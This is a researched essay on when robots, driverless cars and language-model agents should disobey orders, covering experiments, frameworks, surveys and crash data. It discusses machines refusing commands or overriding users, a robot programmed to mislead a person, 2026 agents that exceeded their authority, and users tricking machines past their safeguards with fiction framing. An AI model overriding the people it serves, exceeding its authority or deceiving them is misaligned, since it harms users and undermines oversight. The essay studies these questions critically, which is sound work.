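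The two refusals have different causes. The first time, the order passes all the reasoning checks, and the robot stops only because its walking program reads the sonar sensors before taking a step. The software then records that there is no support ahead, so the second order fails the fifth check before the robot tries to move.

The promise works because the rule about edges allows exceptions. The rules Briggs and Scheutz give for the example include no check on whether the person is standing close enough to catch the robot or is telling the truth.

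Under the rules, any possible harm also justifies a refusal, however unlikely it is. A robot can trip on any floor, so one with a complete list of hazards would refuse almost everything. The demonstration avoids this because the engineers listed only a few hazards, so the robot would walk into any they left out.

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics require a robot to prevent harm to people first, then obey them, and then protect itself. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* points out that the Nao reverses the last two, putting its own protection above obedience. This is sensible when a careless order would wreck an expensive machine, but it could be a serious mistake if someone needed the robot to risk damage in a rescue.

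Briggs and Scheutz describe their demonstrations as a proof of concept and call for more systematic tests.

### Stepping in without an order

A robot can also act to prevent an accident when nobody has asked it to. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built one with a "consequence engine", a simulation of the robot and its surroundings that predicts the result of each action open to it. They explain the idea with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole. The software rates the danger of each result from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

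| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks the action that is safest for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, and bumps into her before she reaches the hole. Robots normally avoid collisions, but this one accepts a slow collision because its danger rating is 4, compared with 10 for a fall.

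This is a strict ranking, so any improvement for the person outweighs any harm to the robot. The robot would act to reduce the person's danger from 4 to 3 even if doing so were certain to destroy it.

The team tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. One robot, A, had the consequence engine. A second robot, playing the person, could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it, but swerved to avoid obstacles. Every half second, A's software could simulate the next 10 seconds for about 30 possible actions.

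On its own, robot A avoided the hole every time. In every run with the second robot present, A left its route and cut across the other robot's path, which made the other robot swerve away from the hole. A then continued to its own destination.

The researchers then added a third robot, so that two were heading for the hole at about the same time. In 33 runs, A rescued both robots 3 times, one robot 16 times and neither 14 times. In a blog post with the same title, Winfield (2014) says there was clearly time to save one. In the failed runs, A "dithers" by starting towards one robot, turning towards the other almost at once, and reaching neither in time.

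A made a new choice every half second, and nothing in its rules favoured finishing a rescue it had already begun. The team had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that robots in one of Asimov's later novels break such ties at random and then stick to their choice. A rule like that would probably have saved at least one robot in most of the 14 failures, and it would also have made A easier to predict once it had started moving.

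The arena was much simpler than a real building. Overhead cameras supplied every robot's position, a laptop ran the simulation, and the researchers gave A the location of the hole. The second robot was heading for the hole in every run, so the trials could not measure how often A would block someone who was in no danger, such as a worker walking up to the edge to inspect it. The balance of right and wrong departures depends heavily on that rate, as the calculation showed.

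*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a formal model of this consequence engine and uses model checking, an automated search through the states a model can reach, to verify that the engine chooses actions that keep people safe if it can. The proof takes the engine's priorities as given, so someone still has to decide them. The language for writing them ranks individuals first and outcomes second, which is too simple for a home robot that has to weigh a person's privacy against a duty to report something.

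When robot A bumps into another robot, it is still following its script as a whole, because a higher rule requires the bump. Winfield told the magazine Elektor that such robots cannot choose and "are hard-wired to behave in the way they do".

### One line of code

A robot that can predict which of its actions will help a person can also tell which will hurt them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed this with two Nao robots and a game. One robot plays a human, who walks to one of two buttons without knowing which is correct. The other robot knows the correct button and, about once a second, predicts the results of five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button and pointing to either button. It assumes the human will go wherever it points.

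The software gives each player a value that depends on *d*, the distance between the player's predicted final position and the wrong button:

*q* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−10 × (*d* − 0.25)))

A player who ends up on the wrong button gets about 0.08, and a player who ends up well away from it gets nearly 1. A single line of code then determines what the robot tries to maximise:

| Version | What it maximises | What it does |
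|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's value | Points out the correct button if she is heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own value | Goes to the correct button itself and ignores her |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's value | Points to the wrong button if she is heading for the correct one |

If she is walking to the correct button, doing nothing scores about −1 for the aggressive version and pointing to the wrong button scores about −0.08, so it misleads her. It leaves her alone if she is already walking to the wrong button.

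Vanderelst and Winfield support building ethical robots, but conclude that engineering can't prevent this kind of misuse and that governments need to legislate. They consider requiring each robot to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server before it will run, but doubt this would stop a determined designer or hacker.

People can misuse a scripted robot too, but it does harm only in ways its programmer worked out beforehand, while a robot that models its victim can adapt to what she does. A minus sign typed by mistake would have the same effect as malice, but an inspector can find and read the line of code that contains it.

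### Five steps for a guide robot

Winfield's arena had one hazard, and the "person" had no plans of her own. A guide robot would have to work out what its user is trying to do. *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) proposes building a robot that could replace a guide dog. Breeding, raising, training and placing a guide dog costs more than $50,000 and takes up to two years, and only about 2% of blind people work with one.

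Guide dogs learn to ignore "hop up", the command to get moving, when obeying it would be dangerous. Mirsky and Stone break the equivalent decision for a robot into five steps:

1. Global objectives: the robot has standing aims, such as keeping its handler safe.
2. Local objectives: it works out what she wants now, such as reaching the bank.
3. Plan recognition: it works out how she intends to get there, for instance by which of two crossings.
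4. Consistency check: it tests whether her instruction conflicts with the standing aims.
5. Mediation: it decides what to do about a conflict. It might wait for the car to pass, lead her to the other crossing or refuse to move.

The second and third steps make this more than a safety cut-out. Mirsky and Stone don't count a wheelchair that stops its user from hitting a wall as intelligently disobedient, because it doesn't reason about where the user wants to go. In an example Mirsky gave later, a handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing she can't manage. A robot that recognises her plan can suggest another route at the turn, long before it would have to hold her back at the kerb.

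The extra steps also give the robot more chances to make a mistake. If it got each of the five steps right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all five right only 77% of the time. In some of the other cases, it would refuse needlessly because it had misread where the user was going. Mirsky and Stone would therefore measure how often the robot resolves a conflict without disobeying, for example by asking the user what she meant.

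If talking fails, they want the robot to be able to enforce its decision in specific, hazardous situations. It would need enough force to stop its handler without hurting her, and correcting a drift towards the edge of the pavement takes a different kind of force from an emergency stop. They acknowledge that enforcing the decision may conflict with her right to make her own, and say that the robot's designers become accountable once it can override her.

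Training could help handlers predict when a robot will refuse. A new handler spends about two weeks learning to work with a guide dog, and Mirsky and Stone think people could adapt to a robot in a similar way. Other people who encounter the robot, such as a cyclist at a crossing, would not have had this training.

### Levels of disobedience

What counts as disobedience depends on how much freedom a machine already has. Mirsky sets this out in a scale from L0 to L5, based on the levels used for vehicle automation:

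| Level | Example of the machine | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| L0: none | Factory arm with a fixed routine | None, though a faulty motor can make it look disobedient |
| L1: support | Grammar checker that suggests corrections | Corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user dismisses the suggestion |
| L2: occasional | Robot vacuum cleaner | Refuses to go on cleaning with a small animal in its path |
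| L3: limited | Surgical robot that stitches wounds and calls a surgeon for complications | Pauses a surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| L4: full, within constraints | Warehouse robot in a fenced site | Goes through a restricted safety zone in an emergency |
| L5: full | Software that runs a farm | Switches the farm to a crop outside its original mission |

The scale is useful because it separates a refusal at L2, which leaves the user roughly where she was, from an L4 machine that breaks a limit other people may rely on. Its examples are less consistent. Mirsky says the user has the final decision on a correction at L1, but the grammar checker in the table reverses that decision after she makes it. If the "error" is a word the lawyer chose on purpose, the software damages the contract it was supposed to protect. Mirsky also counts OpenAI's effort to make ChatGPT less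 flattering as L2 disobedience, but by that standard almost any case of not telling people what they want to hear would count.

At L3, the machine takes control from a person for a limited time. Mirsky finds most working examples in land, air and underwater navigation, which she attributes to navigation's clear goals, well-defined rules and reliable sensor data. Disobedience is riskier in surgery, education and mental health care because the rules are unclear and the results of a decision may appear late or not at all.

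The car that breaks the speed limit for a passenger in a medical crisis is an L4 case. Driving 10 kilometres to hospital at 70 km/h instead of 50 km/h would save less than three and a half minutes, but the car would have almost twice as much kinetic energy in a collision. It would have to judge whether the passenger is really ill, whether the minutes saved matter, how much danger it is creating for people on the pavement, and whether an ambulance could reach her sooner. Mirsky says L4 disobedience is rare in today's machines because the deliberation it needs is beyond current technology.

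She sets limits on early work. The machine and its human teammates should fully share objectives, and the boundaries within which it may act alone should be clearly defined. Researchers should start in controlled settings, and human designers should keep ultimate control.

These limits exclude some of the best-known examples. A speeding car doesn't share all its objectives with everyone affected, because the passenger wants to arrive quickly and the pedestrian wants the car to slow down. As an example of a clear boundary, Mirsky says a robot moving among people should always avoid collisions, but Winfield's robot saved others by nearly colliding with them. L4 disobedience means breaking a constraint, so designers would also need a second, firmer set of limits to specify which constraints the machine may break. A guide robot that refuses to step into traffic fits Mirsky's conditions much better,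 since it shares its handler's goal of reaching the other side.

### Reasons, overrides and liability

Mirsky is mostly concerned with when a machine should disobey, while Slavkovik and colleagues concentrate on what should happen next. They argue that a refusal is meaningless unless the machine can give reasons that justify it. They also think people should have the last word in at least some cases, because machines are sometimes wrong. In their example, a driverless car runs a stop sign and, when its passenger asks why, answers that driving is "optimized for efficiency", which explains the car's behaviour but doesn't justify it.

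The evidence the machine would have to supply depends on why it refuses. If it can't do a task, it should report what it tried and what happened. A refusal on safety grounds needs a safety analysis. If a command would break a norm, the machine should identify the norm and explain why it exists. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) add that the wording of a refusal matters.

Whether the user may then insist depends on the reason:

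| Reason for refusing | May the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical | Yes |
| Antisocial | Yes |
| Illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, a user must accept liability and show that she has the authority to override it. If the machine refused on legal or ethical grounds, she must also argue her case in a structured dialogue. That could work for an office assistant, but a passenger who wants an illegal U-turn has only a few seconds to argue before the car passes the junction.

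In the table, whether a person can override a refusal depends heavily on how the machine classifies its reason for refusing. A passenger may override a refusal to make an illegal U-turn but not a refusal to endanger other road users, yet many illegal U-turns endanger other road users. One of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, because sending them is immoral. According to the table, its user could make it send them by accepting liability. But the recipients haven't consented to the harm any more than a bystander has. A better test might be whether the harm, of whatever kind, falls on someone other than the person giving the order.

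The table applies better to the robot at the edge. Walking off would damage only the robot, so the user could override its refusal in an emergency, though Slavkovik and colleagues add that somebody first has to ask who owns the robot. A person who promises to catch it removes the reason for the refusal rather than overruling it.

Checking every command in this way would slow a machine down, so Slavkovik and colleagues describe three designs that check only some commands. A "deliberately non-compliant" machine refuses everything on a fixed list, such as any task that involves private information. This design is simple to build and justify, but it fails when a dangerous command isn't on the list. A machine with learnt non-compliance builds its own list from experience. A "predictably non-compliant" machine starts checking when a command crosses a threshold, for example because it interrupts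 a task, comes when the battery is low or raises a concern about a norm. The machine then tests, in order, whether the command is feasible, safe, acceptable under the relevant norms and efficient.

Threshold-based checking is a compromise between the fixed list and the learned one. It can catch commands that nobody listed, and designers can still publish the thresholds and the order of the tests. How predictable it is in practice depends on what the thresholds measure, since a user can see a low battery on a display but can't easily see a risk estimate.

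### Constitutions for robots

Briggs and Scheutz had to write their principles in formal logic. Robots that run on language models can take rules in plain English. Roboticists dismissed that idea in 2009, when they said of Asimov's laws, "how the heck do you program that?" In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call such a set of rules a constitution. The model receives it as text at the start of its instructions.

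The team at Google DeepMind generated rules from dangerous scenes instead of writing them all by hand. They started with ordinary photographs taken in homes and offices. An AI model suggested a change that would make a scene risky, such as a small child standing next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules against the bad ones. It also varied the robot's job, because whether an instruction is right can depend on the job. For example, a demolition robot may pick up a chainsaw to cut a table's leg, but a robot butler clearing that table shouldn't.

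In one test, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model flags this as breaking a rule about potential hazards, particularly fire and electricity, and suggests turning off the stove first. The rule doesn't mention leaving a kitchen, so applying it here requires interpretation. That flexibility is the advantage of rules in English, but people who have read the constitution can't be sure how the robot will apply it.

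Sermanet and colleagues measured how often models agreed with people about whether an instruction was undesirable. With the best constitution, models agreed 84.3% of the time, more often than with constitutions written by people or with none, but still disagreed on nearly one judgement in six. Software that automatically amended one constitution, usually by making its rules more general, raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

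Short constitutions depend more on the underlying model being well-intentioned than long, prescriptive ones do, and the long ones held up better when Sermanet and colleagues used an adversarial or compromised model. Detailed rules are therefore most useful when designers have little trust in the machine's judgement. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws and customs differ between places.

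### Judgement and rules in language models

Companies that make general-purpose language models have faced the same choice. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that generally favours good judgement over strict rules. Anthropic argues that rules can't anticipate every situation and lead to bad results where following them doesn't serve their purpose, though it accepts that they are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake would be so serious that predictability matters more. It also wants Claude to raise concerns or decline when it disagrees with the people it works for, but to avoid drastic action of its own, so Claude has more room to refuse than to intervene.

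OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, relies more on ranking instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of developers who build products with the model, then the user's. This ranking determines whom the model should obey, but a pedestrian near a robot gives it no instructions, so she depends on OpenAI's rules to protect her.

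Written principles don't guarantee that a machine will follow them. In 2026, AI companies disclosed cases in which agents built on language models had exceeded their authority. An agent that does this to finish a task isn't protecting anyone, so the case for intelligent disobedience doesn't cover it. But a developer who lets a machine break rules for good reasons also has to stop it from breaking them for bad ones.

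Mirsky also warns that users could trick a machine that can disobey into disobeying its own safeguards, much as they already get round models' safety rules by presenting harmful requests as fiction. Sermanet and colleagues note that researchers have already used such tricks on commercial robots, so the danger extends to physical machines. Mirsky suggests adding a second layer of protection around the disobedience mechanism itself.

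### What tests of models can show about robots

A robot has to recognise a danger, choose a response, time it correctly and carry it out with the body it has. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests several of these abilities separately. Its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, draws on injury reports from American emergency departments. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 generated images. The images test whether a model respects a particular robot's physical limits.

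The models did best on text, where GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in a scenario 92.3% of the time on average. The top models were less accurate at predicting the effects of an action, scoring 74% on whether it would make an injury more or less likely and 66% on how severe the most likely injury would be afterwards. This is a problem for a robot meant to intervene, because it has to predict whether its own action will help. Accuracy also fell when models had to spot risks in video, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

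The researchers also asked for the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos. A person walking at a normal pace covers about a metre in 0.75 seconds, so a robot that reacted that late could miss the chance to catch someone at the top of the stairs.

The models did worst on questions about the robot's own physical limits. A model might be given a 20-kilogram lifting limit and have to point to the objects in a picture that its robot can safely lift. Even the best model broke the stated limits in 38.6% of cases, and the worst did so in 75%. The models made the most errors when choosing objects to suit a particular gripper.

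Giving models more time to reason reduced these errors, and so did training them on examples of such reasoning. But a robot that has to catch a falling child can't reason for long. The small, fast models that can run on board a robot generally scored lower than the large ones.

These results are for models from September 2025, and newer ones may well do better. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released a new reasoning model for robots, described in *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). The model outputs text, so other parts of the robot have to turn its conclusions into movement. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2026) also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a test of how such a model coordinates safety measures and deals with uncertainty.

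Failing these tests is stronger evidence than passing them. A model that can't recognise a scald risk in a written description is unlikely to prevent one in a kitchen, where it must first notice the hazard itself. But a model that passes has answered questions about scenes that somebody else selected and described. Jindal and colleagues discarded written scenarios on which human raters disagreed too much, which makes the answers more reliable but removes many of the unclear cases where judgement matters most. The scenarios also come from injury reports, so they provide little evidence of how often a model would raise false alarms on an ordinary day.

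*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after their release, similarly points out that the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark checks a model's behaviour under test conditions but doesn't certify the complete robot or establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A hospital might let a delivery robot block a corridor to stop a patient from falling, while a warehouse with fast-moving forklifts might forbid it to stop there at all.

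Designers can limit how much depends on the language model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system in which the model reasons about safety before acting, while simpler subsystems below it handle tasks such as avoiding collisions. Like the checkers in driving software, these subsystems can catch some of the model's mistakes, such as moving an arm towards somebody's face. They can't catch a decision to hand a child a cup of hot coffee, because that involves no collision.

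## What people expect and accept

People may refuse to ride in a machine that departs from its script, or object to sharing a street with it, even if engineers show that it does so at sensible moments. Researchers have therefore asked the public when a driverless car should break a rule and how a robot should turn down an order. The answers can establish what people accept, but not whether a departure makes anyone safer, because the people answering don't know how often the machine would misjudge the situation.

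### Pavements, speed limits and crowds

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019) analyses 178 responses to a consultation that ran from November 2018 to February 2019. Three topics concerned departures from the rules of the road: driving onto the pavement, exceeding the speed limit and "edging through" a crowd.

| Should the car ever... | Number who answered | In favour | Against |
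|---|---|---|---|
| mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass? | 124 | 70 (56%) | not counted |
| mount the pavement to avoid a collision? | 124 | 64 (52%) | not counted |
| mount the pavement to keep traffic moving? | 124 | 46 (37%) | not counted |
| exceed the speed limit within accepted tolerances? | 123 | about half | about 60 |
| edge through pedestrians? | 125 | about 30 | about 60 |

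Four groups each sent between 15% and 18% of the responses: carmakers and developers, lawyers, private individuals, and transport consultancies and professional bodies. Because respondents chose whether to take part, and a large company's response counted the same as one citizen's, the percentages show how interested parties divided rather than what the British public thinks.

Most people who would let a self-driving car mount the pavement argued that it should have the same options as a human driver. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, pointed out that the public already accepts a hierarchy of rules, in which a driver may go onto an empty pavement to avoid a child in the road. Many supporters added conditions; a bus and coach operators' association, for example, wanted a speed limit of about 5 km/h.

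Some opponents argued on principle that pavements are for people. Others doubted that the manoeuvre would work, since hitting the kerb could burst a tyre and somebody could step out of a garden hidden from the sensors. Transport Systems Catapult, an innovation centre, thought that swerving would very rarely be the best choice on roads with a 30 mph limit. It added that a ban would reassure people that they could walk on the pavement without fear of a car swerving into them. This is an argument for predictability as a benefit in itself, because everyone who uses the pavement would be reassured even if no car ever needed to swerve.

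In a poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 28 people (80% of respondents) said cars should never mount the pavement. One of them pointed out that deaf and blind people might not know an emergency vehicle was nearby. A pedestrian who hears a siren and sees the flashing lights may expect cars to move aside, but the same movement would surprise a deaf person facing the other way.

On speeding, the consultation asked only about "current accepted tolerances". Police guidance sets these at 10% plus 2 mph, which would let a car do 35 mph in a 30 mph zone, with 36% more kinetic energy. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety replied that the tolerance exists because speed-measuring equipment is imprecise and the police concentrate on serious offences, and that it does not permit speeding. Transport Systems Catapult predicted that manufacturers would compete to use the whole tolerance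 until it became the new limit. The infrastructure company Amey, however, said that a car overtaking a lorry may need to speed up briefly to get past the lorry in time if it detects a broken-down vehicle ahead in its own lane.

The RAC, a motoring organisation, put similar questions to 2,201 members of its opinion panel in January 2019. Of these, 68% would let an automated car exceed the limit to maintain traffic flow, 75% to avoid braking sharply at a lower limit, and 85% in the interests of safety. The last question gave the example of "overtaking a vehicle quickly to avoid a collision", which assumes that speeding would avoid the collision. Phil Goodwin, a professor who responded to the consultation, called the idea that speeding while overtaking can make people safer a "folk myth". The RAC asked only motorists, although much of the extra danger would fall on pedestrians and cyclists.

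The question about crowds was whether a car should ever push slowly through people on foot if anyone who stood still might be hurt. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission call the opponents a majority in a separate summary, but in their full analysis they count about 60 of 125, just under half. Many opponents found the idea shocking, and several mentioned blind people and wheelchair users, who might not be able to move out of the way.

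The strongest support came from Charles Fox, who uses game theory to study how driverless cars and pedestrians interact. He argued that a car must pose a small but credible threat. Otherwise people will learn that it always gives way and will go first every time, so it will make no progress. A thief could exploit the same weakness to stop a perfectly predictable car by stepping in front of it.

The wording probably affected this result too. One respondent, Apollo Vehicle Safety, distinguished between creeping forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately letting the car touch someone, which it thought unlikely ever to be acceptable. If the question had described a car that creeps forward but always stops before contact, some opponents might have answered differently.

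Several respondents wanted to leave such decisions to the person in the driving seat. The Metropolitan Police said that the car should always obey the law and that this person should decide on any deviation. That would keep the machine's behaviour simple, but it would not work for a driverless taxi carrying only passengers.

### "Careful and competent"

Britain's Department for Transport published its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* in June 2026. The study covers six workshops with 84 members of the public in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, who were given time to learn about the subject before they formed a view. The 45 drivers and 39 non-drivers met separately. They discussed the legal standard behind the government's draft safety principles, which requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The researchers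 wanted a range of views and didn't try to represent the whole country.

Participants agreed that completing a trip without incident doesn't make a driver careful and competent if the driver breaks rules on the way. Drivers in all three places tended to list both obeying the rules and being predictable as qualities of a good driver.

They also expected some departures from the rules. Rural drivers wanted an automated car to cross road markings where a safe manoeuvre required it, and worried that rigid rule-following would frustrate human drivers and provoke them into doing something dangerous. Rural non-drivers wanted the car to stick to the law "unless avoiding an accident", but their list of requirements also included following the Highway Code with no deviation.

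These wishes conflict less than they seem to. Local people expect drivers to go round a broken-down truck when the way is clear, so a car that crossed a line to do so would be predictable even though it broke a rule. The harder cases are departures that people have not learned to expect, such as swerving onto a pavement. Several participants wanted the car to have "common sense" or "intuition", which suggests they hoped it would tell these cases apart without anyone having to list them.

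Before and after the workshops, the researchers asked whether "careful and competent" was a reasonable standard for deciding how safe an automated vehicle is. The share answering yes rose from 38% of 87 people to 73% of 84, and the share who were unsure fell from 45% to 17%. In between, the organisers had used a graph to explain that the standard meant driving better than the average person. Some participants who had first thought the phrase too weak or too vague then accepted it. The 73% figure is therefore a poor guide to what people would think of the standard without the explanation. When the UK government consulted on its safety ambition for self-driving vehicles, 39% of respondents didn't support it, and none of those thought it too strict.

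### Judging the driving and judging the crash

The workshop participants mostly described good driving by what the driver does, such as anticipating hazards and leaving space. They seldom mentioned casualty figures until the organisers brought them up, perhaps partly because few people know the figures. *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, by DG Cities, one of the organisations behind the workshops, reports that 92% of a sample underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, less than half the official number.

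The Department for Transport's researchers recommend that the safety principles specify the behaviour required of a car and treat safety outcomes as the result of that behaviour. This would give the public behaviour it can recognise and predict. But if people are wrong about which behaviour is safe, a car could drive exactly as they expect and still hurt more people than one that drove differently, so a regulator would also have to count injuries. Many of the motorists in the RAC's poll may have made this mistake about speeding.

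Participants also put less emphasis on behaviour when they considered a crash. When a scenario ended in an incident, they rarely found enough mitigating circumstances and usually concluded that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. They may have been right, or knowing the outcome may have made the danger look more obvious than it was.

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) tested this effect directly in two experiments with 1,638 people in total. In the first, an automated car had to either make an emergency stop in its lane or swerve, and both options could lead to a collision with another road user. Some participants learned how likely each collision was, while others learned that the probabilities were unknown. People's preferences varied a good deal with the probabilities when they knew them, and varied much less when they didn't.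 Overall, people regarded braking in lane as a reasonable default, even when it didn't minimise the expected harm.

That default could injure more people than swerving would. Suppose, for illustration, that braking in lane has a 30% chance of hitting someone and swerving has a 20% chance of hitting someone else, who would be hurt just as badly. Over 100 such emergencies, anyone who prefers braking accepts about ten more injuries, 30 instead of 20. But the car can only estimate these risks. If it had overlooked a cyclist, or if the swerve startled another driver, the true risk of swerving might be 40%, and braking would be better by the same margin. Asking more people which manoeuvre they prefer wouldn't show whether the car's estimates are right.

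In the second experiment, participants judged the car's decision after the car had hit somebody. People often make two errors in such judgements. They may condemn a decision because it turned out badly, though nobody could have known that it would, and they may overestimate how easy the result was to foresee. Meder and colleagues found that judgements of staying in the lane were less affected by both errors than judgements of swerving. People therefore judge both the decision and its result, but the result influences them less when the car took the default action of staying in its lane.

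This gives manufacturers a reason unrelated to safety to prefer braking. A company whose car hits a pedestrian while braking can expect a steadier public reaction than one whose car does so while swerving, even if swerving was the safer choice. In nuTonomy's simulated test, described earlier, the planner that prioritized avoiding blame also stayed in its lane, even though this meant a harder crash. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* lists three aims for manufacturers and regulators that may be incompatible: being consistent, avoiding public outrage and not discouraging buyers. Braking in lane by default seems consistent and unlikely to cause outrage, so manufacturers may favor it even where it prevents fewer injuries.

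### Following a robot that has already failed

People may also act differently from how they say they would. In the British workshops, most of the Stirling drivers and some of those in Leicester and Norfolk were reluctant to try an automated bus immediately and said they would wait for enough data. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose real-world safety results. These answers suggest that participants would check a machine's record before relying on it.

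In the best-known experiment on robots in emergencies, by contrast, all of the volunteers followed the robot no matter how well it had performed before, according to CBS News. For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) first had each participant do an ordinary task with the robot, so the participant could see how it behaved. They then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and each participant had to decide whether to follow the robot's instructions. The result surprised the researchers, who thought participants saw the robot as an authority figure and were more inclined to trust it under stress, since people were less likely to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency.

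One of the researchers, Alan Wagner, told the broadcaster that people seem to believe robots know more about the world than they really do and never make mistakes. In a later talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), he said that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't, which can put them in more danger.

The experiment doesn't prove that people who demand evidence would ignore it in a fire, because the workshops and the evacuation involved different people and machines. A better test would record what participants said they would do with an unreliable robot, then put the same participants through a smoke-filled evacuation. Volunteers in a laboratory may also have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe.

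Even so, the result is a problem for designs that rely on human override. In the off-switch game, waiting for permission helps only if the person's answer is informative, and people who follow a robot regardless of its past behavior don't give informative answers. The contrast with the calmer simulations suggests that people may be least willing to overrule a machine in an emergency, when its mistakes would do them the most harm. Robinette and colleagues' robot wasn't disobeying anyone, but people might defer in the same way to a machine that refused an order during a fire, whether or not it had a good reason.

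### Trust after a refusal

A robot that refuses an order is supposed to give reasons, and experiments have begun to measure how people react to them. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) had people read short scenarios in which a robot is given a risky order, then rate its possible responses from 1 to 7 on qualities such as safety, trust and empathy. In one scenario, a supervisor tells the robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot either lifts it, refuses, saying it is "worried this is unsafe", or refuses but offers to bring a dolly to move it. Participants judged refusals that offered an alternative the safest and most trustworthy, and refusals that expressed concern the most empathetic.

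This suggests that people don't resent a justified refusal, at least in a hypothetical scenario. But both refusals in the crate scenario came with a reason, so the ratings can't separate the effect of explaining the refusal from the effect of avoiding the danger. Participants also knew from the scenario that the load was over the limit, so they knew the robot was right. A robot at work will sometimes refuse a crate it could have lifted safely, and the ratings are little evidence of how much people would still trust it after repeated mistakes of this kind.

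Kuzmenko and Shvai used the ratings to build a simulation in which software learns when to refuse a simulated person. Blocking unsafe actions outright eliminated unsafe compliance, and explained refusals helped sustain trust. The trust result is partly built into the simulation, because the simulated person's trust changes according to formulas fitted to the ratings. Training methods designed for safety also made the software more likely to be overly cautious.

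In the simulation, the level of risk at which the robot is meant to refuse also shifts with the person's trust and mood, so someone might get a different answer to the same order on a good day and a bad one. That could make each refusal more tactful but harder to predict.

People may also lose one kind of trust in a machine while keeping another. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a small humanoid robot deliberately violated participants' trust and then tried to repair it. Their moral trust, roughly whether they saw the robot as honest and well-meaning, fell clearly after the violation, but their trust in its performance showed no statistically significant change. Overall trust rose again after the repair. Technical problems left only 14 of the 24 participants in the analysis, so the study could easily have missed a real fall in performance trust. If the pattern held for cars,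 a passenger whose car broke a rule for no apparent reason might still think it a capable driver but no longer trust it to act in her interest.

For cars, the evidence on explanations is largely what people say they want. In a survey in *What's Happening* (2025), 21 of 30 people felt uneasy when they couldn't understand an automated vehicle's behaviour, particularly when it did something unexpected, and 27 believed they would trust the car significantly more if it could explain its actions. One participant gave the example of a car saying it had turned left to avoid a parked car. The survey didn't ask about a car that breaks a traffic rule, where an explanation would have to show that breaking the rule was justified.

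An explanation can also be wrong. Tesla and Waymo already have displays that tell passengers some of what the car is doing, but *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) says that researchers still know very little about how errors in such explanations affect people's trust. These errors could matter a great deal when a car departs from its script. If a car falsely detects a pedestrian, crosses a solid line and tells its passenger that it is avoiding someone, she may approve of the manoeuvre and trust the car more.

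## What driverless cars have done on public roads

Surveys can't show whether a car that startles people is also more likely to hurt them. By 2026, driverless taxis had driven far enough for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Most of the evidence concerns one American company, Waymo, because it publishes how many miles its cars drive, while its competitors publish few or no such figures.

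### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel and takes its human crash rates from police records and state mileage data. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the headline results: 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo did the research and had an interest in the result, but outsiders can check the crash counts against reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

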